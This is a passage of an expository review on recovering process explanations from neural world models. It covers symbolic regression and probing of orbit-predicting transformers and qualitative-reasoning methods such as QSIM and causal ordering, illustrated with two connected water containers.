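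Their Lorenz experiment is a simpler version of Champion's. They simulated one long trajectory, mixed the three variables into ten measurements with random weights, and trained a network with a linear encoder, a small middle network that computes rates of change, and a decoder that reverses the encoder. Then they distilled the middle network into formulas. These differ from the textbook equations partly because the encoder can learn any linear mixture of the original variables. But two of the three formulas also contain products of three variables, which a linear change of variables can't create from the Lorenz equations, where products have at most two. These terms are errors, either in what the network learned or in how the search approximated it.

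On a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, the network was more accurate than the formulas, with a mean squared error of 8.2 compared with 15.7. The formulas' error fell to 12.7 after the encoder and decoder were retrained around them. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, the formulas were far more accurate than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had fitted its one trajectory with a collection of local rules. The formulas could not reproduce these rules because the search allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication and limited the formulas' length. That restriction suits the Lorenz system, which needs nothing else. For a system with a sudden switch, such as water coming to the boil, the same restriction would smooth out the switch, which a process explanation has to include.

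### What the architecture supplied

Comparing these methods with the parts of Forbus's fluid flow shows how much they discover. In a graph network for the containers, the modeller supplies the individuals. The design also specifies, before training, that something passes along the pipe and changes the state of each container, which covers most of the influences. The network then learns from the data how the flow depends on the two levels, which is the relation. This relation also shows that the flow falls to zero when the levels are equal. The methods do not discover the direction of causation, because the network computes accelerations from positions and cannot do the reverse.

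The same data can lead to quite different accounts, depending on which network the researchers choose. Cranmer and colleagues trained a second network design on the simulations from which they had extracted forces. Its messages are energies, and its predictions follow from the total energy by Hamilton's equations. For charges it gave an energy proportional to $q_1 q_2 / r$, which is also correct. This account explains the motion through energies alone, rather than through charges pushing each other.

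Some designs leave even less to discover. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten data points and the differential equation that the system obeys, then extracted the exact solution, such as a formula for the temperature along a rod at any time. They had supplied the heat equation during training, so they could not have discovered it from the network.

Graph networks are defended as making only weak, general assumptions. Cranmer and colleagues argue that nearly all the physics of everyday life can be described as rules for how pairs of things interact. The same design found a spring law, two laws of attraction and a force with a threshold, so it can't have contained any of these laws. Lemos and colleagues add that no theory can be discovered without some constraints. For instance, a search for equations of motion has to start from concepts of space and time. They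 acknowledge that their own result depended on Newton's second and third laws and on spherical symmetry, and that their choice of coordinates and logarithmic scales helped.

This is a good defence of the formulas. The assumption of separate, additive interactions can be tested to some extent. If forces depended on three particles at once, a network with only two numbers in each message would probably predict worse than one with a hundred. For springs, the two-number network predicted just as well. But the defence doesn't show that the network discovered the interactions, since they were assumed from the start. It also applies only to systems whose parts are known. For a lava lamp or a flame, it is unclear what the nodes of the graph would be.

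Tan and colleagues warn that a network without a suitable division may spread one relationship over several components, so that a formula for any one component describes only part of it. They mention a transformer trained on planetary orbits, which had no part reserved for forces between pairs of bodies. It predicted the orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on its force predictions gave different laws for different samples.

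## Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained the orbit transformer that Tan and colleagues mention. They wanted to know whether a general-purpose network would arrive at Newton's law of gravitation from orbits alone, as the graph networks had. They took the question from the history of astronomy. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. That is enough to predict where a planet will be, but it gives no reason for the motion and applies only to orbits. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies,

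$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do the tides.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin. The training set contained 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer reads its input.

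On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. By the researchers' measurements, a forecast that leaves each planet where it was would score about 0.998. Compared with that forecast, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

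### The inductive bias probe

An ordinary probe can't tell which of several readable descriptions a network uses, so Vafa and colleagues devised an *inductive bias probe*, in which they train the network further on a new task and examine how it generalises. An inductive bias is what a learner tends to assume when the data leave several answers open. If the transformer has organised what it learned around masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples of a new quantity that depends on these to generalise in the same terms.

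The procedure is easiest to follow in one of the simpler test worlds, a row of five squares. Each sequence starts at square 1 and lists moves to the right, moves to the left and pauses. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause" both end on square 2.

1. Train a network to predict the next move in such sequences.
2. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1. Label 100 sequences according to the square they end on.
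3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Let the fine-tuned copy label sequences it has not seen.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all, and compare the predicted labels in pairs.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the square on which sequence $x$ ends, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for its predicted label after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

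$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures how often two sequences that end on the same square get the same label, and D-IB measures how often two sequences that end on different squares get different labels. Both are needed because a network that labels everything 0 has a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that an uninformative network gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On the five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, although every move it predicted was legal.

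In Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62. Vafa and colleagues found that this was partly because the fine-tuned networks tended to give the same label to different boards that allow the same next moves. This fits Brodjian and colleagues' argument that a network needs to keep only as much of the past as prediction requires.

The Othello scores also raise a doubt about the probe. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on 20 million games made the network worse. Yet the trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more counters on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Training had evidently taught the network something about the board that the two scores did not reflect. However, Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores tend to transfer better to such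 tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

The true state of an orbit is six numbers that give the masses, relative position and relative velocity of a planet and its star. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the label was a weighted sum of these numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. They also fitted a simple model, which they call an oracle, to the same examples, but gave it the six numbers directly. If the transformer generalised from the true state, it would give similar labels to two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar labels to orbits in very different states and different labels to orbits in nearly the same state.

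### Five samples, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues then tested the transformer on force. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions and ran PySR on each, with the true masses and distance as inputs.

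| Sample | Formula for the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

For the oracle's predictions, the search returned Newton's law all five times.

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's, as in the training data, it never exceeds 0.001, and the formula for sample 2 is effectively the constant 0.54. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples are random draws from one test set. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the predictions, so the search returned a different arbitrary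 formula each time.

In this test, the oracle was a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the two training examples with the most similar states and averages their forces. It contains no law of gravitation. Newton's law therefore describes the physics correctly but is unfaithful to the oracle, much as the explanation by pressure is unfaithful to a network that copies old recordings of the containers. Fitting a formula to a network's outputs can show that they vary as a law requires, but not that the network computed them using that law.

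The comparison was also uneven, because the oracle received the masses and the transformer had to infer them. A star's mass can be calculated from the size and period of an orbit around it, but a planet's can't, because these simulations left out the pulls between planets that might have revealed it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies of comparable mass that orbit each other, whose motion reveals both masses. The results were nearly the same, so missing information about the masses can't be the whole explanation.

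The formula they extracted in this second setting was $m_1 / e^{r}$. They call it nonsensical, and it is certainly wrong as physics. But it is mostly right as a pair of qualitative proportionalities, since the force rises with one of the masses and falls with distance, and only the other mass is missing. Forbus's flow process specifies no more than this about how the flow rate depends on the pressures. Given the five formulas above, this one formula is weak evidence that the network had learned even this much. Still, a test designed for exact laws can overlook a relation that is good enough for a process explanation.

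### When fine-tuning fails

Poor transfer doesn't show that the transformer used no law to predict orbits, because a model that has learned a law may still fail to apply it to unexplained numbers. Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the coordinates of an orbit and the strength of the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that those 10 numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor, even though any of these models could have written out Newton's law on request.

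Fine-tuning also changes the network under examination. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe for force before any fine-tuning. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, the correlation of its predictions was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as though the Sun were pushing the planet away. They suggest this happened because the fine-tuning data came from a single solar system, so the star's mass never varied, and because the deeper layers lost some of their information about speed and distance during fine-tuning while keeping the mass.

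This is good evidence that a network that fails the test can still contain information about force. It is less certain how much damage the original test did. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues found best for predicting force vectors, and a higher rate changes a network more. They also list 10,000 orbits for training their probe, so it seems to have had far more varied data than the fine-tuned network.

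The probe's readings did not yield Newton's law either. The best formula was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term, and in a simpler candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force *grows* with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4.

Internò and colleagues saw the opposite error in a supernova simulation. The networks predicted the explosion poorly, and linear probes for its internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the networks the quantity during the test, so a good result after fine-tuning is no safer to interpret than a bad one.

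In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) give the clearest sign that fine-tuning can miss what a network uses. They trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits of one planet around one star, again with 7,000 bins, and fine-tuned each on 25 force readings per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain transformer averaged 0.337.

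Gravity points from the planet towards the star, and both positions are in the input, so finding its direction doesn't require a law of gravitation. The transformer can hardly predict a planet's next position without using its present one, yet fine-tuning still failed to make it derive the direction from the positions. The best of nine versions at this task reached 0.544. It used positions relative to the star, and its training also encouraged the latent state to change in step with the planet's movement. This result rests on one training run per version. A different version made the most accurate forecasts.

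Vafa and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to describe the network's internal computation. Their probe tests what the network can be adapted to do, and its poor adaptation matters to anyone who hopes to reuse it for new problems in mechanics. But we can infer very little from the failed transfer about how the network predicts orbits.

### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

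Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to features of the transformer and its training that have little to do with gravity. The first is that the transformer has to learn the order of the bins. It represents each bin by a vector, its embedding, which is random at first, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins start out no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a weighted sum of the embedding's components recovered the coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues mapped a circular orbit through these embeddings, it broke up into four blurred clouds.

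They measured how quickly the order emerges in small transformers trained on sine waves. With $D$ for the number of training tokens and $V$ for the number of bins, the shortfall was close to

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

So maintaining the same quality with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped much less when $D$ was already large.

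Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker". They reason that a network that can't recover distances can't compute a force that depends on them. But the map concerns only the embeddings, and later layers can combine them in more complicated ways, as they partly concede. The network located planets well enough to predict their orbits, and when Internò and colleagues replicated it, they could read force from its tenth layer.

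An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when the network predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies off. Bins limit this by rounding every prediction to a permitted value. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than the best choice of bins for every size of training set they tried.

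The network still had to learn either an ellipse or a force, and Liu and colleagues found that this depended on how many past positions it could see. Newton's law fixes a planet's acceleration, so for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\,\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3},$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star and $M$ is the star's mass. The two latest positions are enough, and the last term is the pull of the star. Fitting an ellipse is easier with many positions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with contexts of different lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse (the lengths of its two axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is).

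| Positions in context | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse ($R^2$) | Error of long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The change between these lengths was gradual. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. In their summary for the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, they write that a network with the right assumptions "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces".

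### A force that may not be in use

The simulations behind these scores are simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. Each has one planet, the star never moves, and $GM$ equals 1 for every orbit. The force per unit of the planet's mass is therefore always $1/r^2$ towards the same point, so it depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as an input. The force becomes readable if the network computes some suitable function of that position, for any purpose.

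Accurate prediction can also make a force readable as a by-product. Rearranging the equation above gives the force by adding and subtracting three successive positions. If the latent state near the output holds the two latest positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can recover the force's approximate direction and strength along each axis, even if the network didn't use the force to make its prediction. Kantamneni and colleagues encountered the same problem with springs.

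The difference between the two networks is better evidence than the score of 0.999 alone. Both networks receive the latest position, but the force is easier to read in only one of them, so the input alone doesn't explain the result. However, an $R^2$ of 0.9 doesn't mean that a quantity is absent. With $GM$ fixed, two positions determine the whole ellipse, and any position determines the force, so both networks have all the information either account needs. The probes show which quantities are easier to read from each network.

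Showing that the short-context network uses the force would require changing the network's representation of it, and the interchange test used for the flow between the containers would work here too. In the base run, the planet would be at distance 1 from the star, where the force is 1. In the source run, it would be at distance 2, where the force is 0.25. An experimenter would copy the activations that seem to hold the force from the source run into the base run. With the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the equation above puts the planet's next position about 0.03 farther from the star than it would be without the swap. If the network's prediction shifts by this amount, and shifts as the equation predicts for many other pairs of runs, the network uses the force. Liu and colleagues report no such intervention. They also didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so their results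 don't show that the short-context network would transfer any better than the original.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, a context of two positions, can't be applied directly to the original problem either, because Vafa and colleagues gave their stars masses between half and five times that of the Sun. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so they don't determine its next position. At least one more position is needed to show how the path bends. Two are enough for Liu and colleagues because they made every star the same.

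### One orbit, two explanations

The long-context network made better forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. At the noise level that worked best in their earlier experiments, a velocity computed from two positions would be off by about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 moves at a speed of 1. Averaging over a hundred positions removes most of that error. Selecting the network with the lowest forecast error would therefore have favored the one in which the force is harder to find.

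The choice matters for a process explanation. In Newton's account, the star's pull directly influences the planet's velocity, and the velocity directly influences its position. In Kepler's, the shape of the ellipse never changes and the planet's position follows from the ellipse and the time, so nothing acts on anything else. A researcher who extracted Kepler's account from the long-context network could have a description that was faithful to the network and correct for every orbit in the data but contained no influences.

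Disturbing an orbit could show whether a network computes forces or fits ellipses. Suppose a collision knocks the planet onto a new path halfway through a sequence. A network that computes the pull from the two latest positions would predict correctly again as soon as both positions came after the collision. One that fits an ellipse to a hundred positions would keep mixing the old path with the new for much longer. Liu and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar situations. The training data don't favour computing forces over fitting ellipses, because an undisturbed planet with no neighbours pulling on it follows its ellipse exactly. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time without using forces.

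## From learned dynamics to influences, processes and causal direction

Even a correct equation for how fast each quantity changes is only part of a process explanation. The explanation also requires working out which quantities raise or lower which rates, where an effect starts and stops, which effects belong to the same process, and what causes what.

The two containers are simple enough to show each step in full. Give them equal cross-sections, measure the levels in metres and time in minutes, and suppose that the equations recovered from a network are

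$$\frac{dh_A}{dt} = -0.5\,(h_A - h_B), \qquad \frac{dh_B}{dt} = 0.5\,(h_A - h_B).$$

At levels of 1.0 and 0.6, the rates are −0.2 and +0.2 metres a minute.

### Keeping only the signs

A partial derivative measures how much a result changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. There are four partial derivatives for the containers.

| | Effect of a higher level in A | Effect of a higher level in B |
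|---|---|---|
| On the rate of change of $h_A$ | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| On the rate of change of $h_B$ | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The signs are the same for every pair of levels, so a qualitative account can keep them and drop the numbers. For example, the level in B rises faster when A is fuller and more slowly when B is fuller. The four signs summarize the chain of links in Forbus's flow process, from level through pressure and flow rate to amount.

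A researcher doesn't need a formula for this step, because the procedure that trains a neural network can also compute its derivatives. But the signs depend on which quantities the researcher has chosen. If we describe the containers by the level in A and the total $u = h_A + h_B$, the second equation becomes

$$\frac{dh_B}{dt} = 0.5\,(2h_A - u),$$

and the derivative with respect to $u$ is negative. More water in the system now seems to slow the filling of B. This is true, because with A's level fixed any extra water must be in B, but nobody would call it a mechanism.

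The length of the network's time step also affects which influences appear in its predictions. Suppose a third container, C, is joined to B by an identical pipe. The rate of change in C depends only on B and C. Over a whole step, though, extra water in A raises B, which raises C, so the network's prediction for C also depends on A. That dependence is about a quarter as strong as the dependence on B with one-minute steps, and about a fortieth as strong with steps of a tenth of a minute. An effect that fades relative to direct effects as the step gets shorter is indirect, so listing it as a separate influence would be a mistake.

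A trained network's derivatives can also have the wrong sign in places, since training usually rewards accurate predictions rather than accurate slopes. In *Learning Qualitative Models from Numerical Data*, Žabkar, Možina and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in scattered measurements. They define a function as having a positive qualitative relation with $x$ over a region if its partial derivative with respect to $x$ is positive throughout that region. Their method, Padé, estimates the derivative at each data point from neighbouring points and keeps only the sign. An ordinary decision-tree program then divides the space into regions with one sign each.

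They tested Padé on functions with known derivatives, using 1,000 random points with $x$ and $y$ between −10 and 10. For $x^3 - y$, where the first term is usually much larger than the second, the simplest way of estimating derivatives got the sign of the derivative with respect to $y$ right at only 73 to 75% of the points. The trees built from those signs were 96 to 100% accurate, because the errors were scattered randomly enough for the tree program to treat them as noise. The trees also corrected errors caused by heavy noise in the data for $x^2 - y^2$, where 80% of the signs but 92% of the tree's predictions were correct. For $\sin x \sin y$, the trees did little better than guessing even though more than 80% of the signs were correct, because the signs alternate like the squares of a chessboard and the program couldn't learn that pattern. This way of cleaning up signs therefore suits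 systems with a few large regions of constant sign, such as the containers.

### Where effects start and stop

Now raise the pipe so that it joins the containers at a height of 0.5 metres. Water can leave a container only while its level is above that height. If the level in B is below the pipe, water from A falls freely out of the end, and the level in B no longer matters. The flow from A to B is

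$$F = 0.5\,\big[\max(h_A, 0.5) - \max(h_B, 0.5)\big],$$

which gives four regions.

| Levels | Rate of change of $h_B$ | Sign for $h_A$ | Sign for $h_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 0.5 | $0.5\,(h_A - h_B)$ | + | − |
| Only A above 0.5 | $0.5\,(h_A - 0.5)$ | + | 0 |
| Only B above 0.5 | $-0.5\,(h_B - 0.5)$ | 0 | − |
| Both below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A's level is 1.0 and B's is 0.6, the rate is still 0.2. When B's level is 0.3 instead, the rate is 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 if B's level is even lower. When A is at 0.4 and B is at 0.2, nothing flows, although A is fuller. If A starts at 0.8 and B at 0.1, A drains towards 0.5 and B rises towards 0.4, so the levels never become equal.

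The height of the pipe is a limit point, where a derivative vanishes. The system has another limit point where the two levels, both above the pipe, become equal. There the derivatives stay the same, but the rate passes through zero and changes sign. A search for limit points therefore has to examine both the rates and their derivatives.

In a trained network, neither kind of boundary will be exact. A smooth network rounds off the corner at 0.5, so its derivative becomes small without reaching zero, and the researcher has to choose a threshold below which to treat it as zero. Many other networks are piecewise linear, and their derivatives jump at many points that have nothing to do with physics. It would be safer to accept a boundary only if a derivative is clearly positive or negative over a wide range on one side and close to zero over a wide range on the other. Padé would also need to change,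 because its definition covers only positive and negative relations, so it would label points more or less at random where the true derivative is zero.

The program QUIN, described in *Qualitative Data Mining and Its Applications* (Bratko and Šuc, 2003), looks for boundaries directly by building a qualitative tree. Its branches are thresholds, and its leaves are statements such as "$z$ increases with $x$ and decreases with $y$". At each branch, QUIN tries every variable and practically every threshold, and keeps the split that best combines few errors with a short description.

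In one study, people operating a simulated container crane had to move a trolley from position 0 to position 60 as fast as possible, with the load hardly swinging at the end. QUIN learned a tree for each operator that related the trolley's speed to its position and the load's swing. For a cautious operator, the speed increased with position up to 20.7, decreased from there to 60.1, and after that depended on the angle of the rope. A bolder operator finished in 20 to 30% less time, and in that operator's tree the speed depended on the swing from the start. These thresholds mark where a person changed strategy, but QUIN would search for a physical threshold, such as the height of a pipe, in the same way.

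Bratko and Šuc also report an experiment much closer to extraction from a network. The researchers treated an industrial crane controller as a black box and had QUIN build trees from its behaviour. The trees helped to explain the main idea of the design. An optimisation step then turned them back into a numerical controller, which worked as well as the original and was simpler. This is good evidence that the trees captured what the original controller did, but QUIN received only its behaviour, so the experiment gives no evidence about how the controller computed it.

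### One flow or two mechanisms?

Because an influence acts only while its process is active, influences that always start and stop together are candidates for a single process. With the raised pipe, the rates for A and B become zero under exactly the same conditions. If there were a flame under B, its water would boil away above a certain temperature whatever the levels were, so the influence of boiling would belong to a different group.

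Switching together doesn't prove that there is a single flow, however. The four signs for the original pipe fit a single flow from A to B, but they also fit two separate mechanisms, such as a drain under A and a tap over B, each with a controller that responds to the difference in levels. The numbers that we dropped with the derivatives help distinguish these cases. At levels of 1.0 and 0.6, the rates are −0.2 and +0.2, and they are equal and opposite for every other pair of levels too. A single flow guarantees this, whereas a separate drain and tap would match perfectly only by a remarkable coincidence or by design.

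The evidence for a shared process is that the ratio between the two rates stays constant while the rates vary. The rates need not be equal. If B had twice the base area of A, its level would rise half as fast as A's fell.

Closing the pipe would drop both rates to zero at once if they come from a single flow, but not if they come from a separate drain and tap. A researcher can run this test on the network by changing the valve setting in its input, provided the training data included closed valves. Otherwise, someone has to close the real pipe.

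Even then, one alternative remains, because the same equations also describe two simultaneous flows, one from A to B at a rate of $0.5h_A$ and one from B to A at $0.5h_B$. This description is wrong for water in a pipe but right for a dissolved substance diffusing between two tanks of still water, where molecules cross in both directions and changes in concentration reflect only the net flow. Closing the connection stops both flows, so it can't distinguish them from a single flow, but marking the molecules in one tank could.

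A program from 1994, MISQ-RT, automated part of this work. Pang and Coghill (2010), in *Learning Qualitative Differential Equation models*, describe four steps.

1. Cut the recorded behaviour wherever a quantity or its rate of change jumps.
2. Learn a separate set of qualitative equations for each segment.
3. Record the range of values in each segment as the conditions under which its equations hold.
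4. Merge segments that have the same equations or the same conditions.

The test case was a model of a plant's water balance, which experts had described with four sets of equations. MISQ-RT produced eight sets, then merged them into six, which together were equivalent to the experts' four. In 2010, Pang and Coghill knew of no other program of its kind that could handle switches between sets of equations.

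Its output is still a set of equations for each region, not a list of processes. Each set describes everything that happens in its region, and a few processes can produce many regions. For example, three processes that switch on and off independently give eight combinations. To identify the processes, a researcher has to compare neighbouring regions and find the terms that appear or vanish together.

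### Learning a qualitative model from behaviour

The second step of MISQ-RT belongs to a family of programs that learn qualitative differential equations. A qualitative differential equation is a list of constraints in the notation of QSIM, Benjamin Kuipers's program for qualitative simulation. A constraint might be that $Y$ is the rate of change of $X$, that $Z$ is the sum of $X$ and $Y$, or that $Y$ always rises with $X$ (written $M^+$) or always falls as $X$ rises (written $M^-$). The learning program generates every constraint that the variables allow, discards those that conflict with the observations, and searches the rest for a good model.

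The standard test in this field is the U-tube, which is two tanks joined by a pipe, so its results apply directly to the containers. The most instructive run is that of QSI, a program that can add variables nobody measured. Given only the amounts of water in the two tanks, it first found a single constraint, that one amount falls as the other rises. Simulating this model gave more behaviours than QSI had been shown, which QSI treats as a sign that something is missing. It then introduced two new variables, $P_1$ and $P_2$, for the rates of change, and found that

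$$V_1 + P_1 = V_2, \qquad V_2 + P_2 = V_1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the amounts. In other words, each rate is the difference between the amounts. (The units don't match, since a rate can't equal an amount, and QSI repairs this afterwards with extra $M^+$ constraints.)

This is nearly the law of the containers, and QSI found it without prior information that rates or differences mattered. The equations also imply that $P_2 = -P_1$. However, the model has a separate rate for each tank and no flow variable that influences both, so it fits a drain in one tank and a tap filling the other as well as it fits a pipe between them.

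Other programs differ mainly in how much input they need and how much output they return. GOLEM learned the U-tube from four states of the system, but it also needed six impossible states written by hand and more than 5,000 background facts. QMN, which works directly on numbers, took 1,000 data points and in one setting returned 362 constraints, far too many to use as an explanation. In tests, ILP-QSI found the right model whenever the data included one of eight particular pairs of states, so two well-chosen observations can be enough. *Learning Qualitative Models of Dynamic Systems*, by Hau and Coiera (1997), shows theoretically that programs can learn QSIM models efficiently from examples of real behaviour, without impossible ones.

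Larger systems are much harder. For glycolysis, the chain of reactions by which cells break down sugar, ILP-QSI needed several months on a computer cluster to narrow more than 27,000 possible models to 35, including the correct one. A later program that learned the chain in three stages took less than two hours and returned two models, one of them correct, though people had to choose the stages.

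Pang and Coghill consider many of these applications proofs of concept, because they require a complete set of qualitative states, which real measurements rarely provide. They make an exception for a study in which the program GENMODEL learned constraints on heart rate, blood pressure and related quantities from six patients' data. The program found the correct constraints, along with some spurious ones that Pang and Coghill attribute to a lack of data.

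A trained world model would help with this problem because a researcher can start it from any levels, as often as necessary, and record a complete set of states without measurement noise. This only helps where the network is accurate, and the training data may lack some of the states needed to complete a set.

### What qualitative simulation guarantees

A researcher can use QSIM to check a candidate model against the network. Kuipers proved in 1986 that if an ordinary differential equation satisfies the model's constraints, QSIM's output includes the sequence of rises, falls and crossings that the equation produces from the given starting state.

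QSIM works by elimination. From each state, it lists every way each quantity could change next, given that quantities change continuously, and deletes only the combinations of changes that violate a constraint. A real solution never violates a constraint, so QSIM never deletes it.

The guarantee does not rule out impossible behaviours. Coiera explains that QSIM determines each new state from the previous one alone, so it can produce an impossible sequence in which each step is possible. Forbus's example is a block on a spring, without friction. The constraints are that velocity is the rate of change of position, that acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and that acceleration falls as position rises. When the block is pulled to the right and released, it swings to the left, comes back and stops for a moment. The constraints allow it to stop where it started, short of that point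 or beyond it. Only the first is physically possible, because the block's energy hasn't changed. The possibilities multiply at the next swing, and they include swings that keep getting wider and swings that alternate between wide and narrow. Later versions of QSIM removed many such sequences by adding constraints on the behaviour as a whole.

So if the network predicts something that isn't on the list, the model is wrong about the network, assuming that the researcher translated the numbers into qualitative states correctly. If the prediction is on the list, little follows, since a model with hardly any constraints allows almost everything. Behaviours on the list that the network never produces are not evidence against the model, because they may be spurious. QSI's rule that extra behaviours mean a missing constraint is therefore risky, although it worked for the U-tube. The guarantee also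 applies only to the equations that the model covers, so if the real tank has a leak and the model has none, the real behaviour may be missing from the list.

### Which way do the causes run?

The constraints in a QSIM model have no causal direction, like the equation for pressure and level. The sign of a derivative doesn't supply one either, because it is the same whichever variable is treated as the cause. A network that predicts rates from levels gives some direction, because the present state determines what happens next. But it doesn't give a direction among quantities that change at the same moment, such as the amount, level and pressure of the water in B.

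Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon proposed causal ordering, a method that computes causal direction from the whole set of equations. Coiera gives the procedure.

1. Find the smallest group of equations that has as many unknowns as equations, and solve it.
2. Put the results into the remaining equations and repeat.
3. Variables solved in a later round depend causally on those from the round before.

Suppose someone has put a measured amount of water $V_0$ into B. With $S$ for the area of the base and $c$ for a constant, the equations are

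$$V = V_0, \qquad h = V/S, \qquad p = c\,h.$$

The first equation can be solved alone and gives the amount. The second then gives the level and the third the pressure, so amount determines level and level determines pressure, which is Forbus's order. If a controller instead adds or removes water until a gauge shows a chosen pressure $p_0$, the first equation becomes $p = p_0$, the other two stay the same, and the order is reversed. Both orders are reasonable, since in the second case the chosen pressure does determine how much water ends up in B.

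The direction therefore comes from knowing which variables are exogenous, or set by something outside the system. The equations for level and pressure don't contain that information. The method also requires every equation to be structural, meaning that it represents a mechanism, and Coiera notes that there is no easy way to tell whether one does. This is a serious problem for equations extracted from a network. The shorter equations for the sum and the difference of the levels, $du/dt = 0$ and $dv/dt = -v$, are true, but neither represents a mechanism. If we treated them as structural, we would wrongly conclude that the difference in levels shrinks by itself.

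Causal ordering does not order the variables inside a feedback loop. Once the levels in the two containers have settled, $h_A + h_B = u$ and $h_A = h_B$. Even when the total $u$ is known, neither equation can be solved alone, so $u$ determines both levels together and neither level comes before the other.

Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown took a different approach in 1984. They wrote equations for the direction in which each quantity is changing (up, down or steady) and called them confluences. For the pipe, the change in flow is the change in A's pressure minus the change in B's. If someone pours water into A, its pressure goes up, but the effect on the flow is ambiguous because the change in B's pressure isn't known yet. De Kleer and Brown resolved such cases with the rule of thumb that any part of the system the disturbance hasn't reached stays the same. The flow then goes up, and B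 fills faster. The order in which the changes spread gives the causal account. No real time passes between the steps, so they called it "mythical causality".

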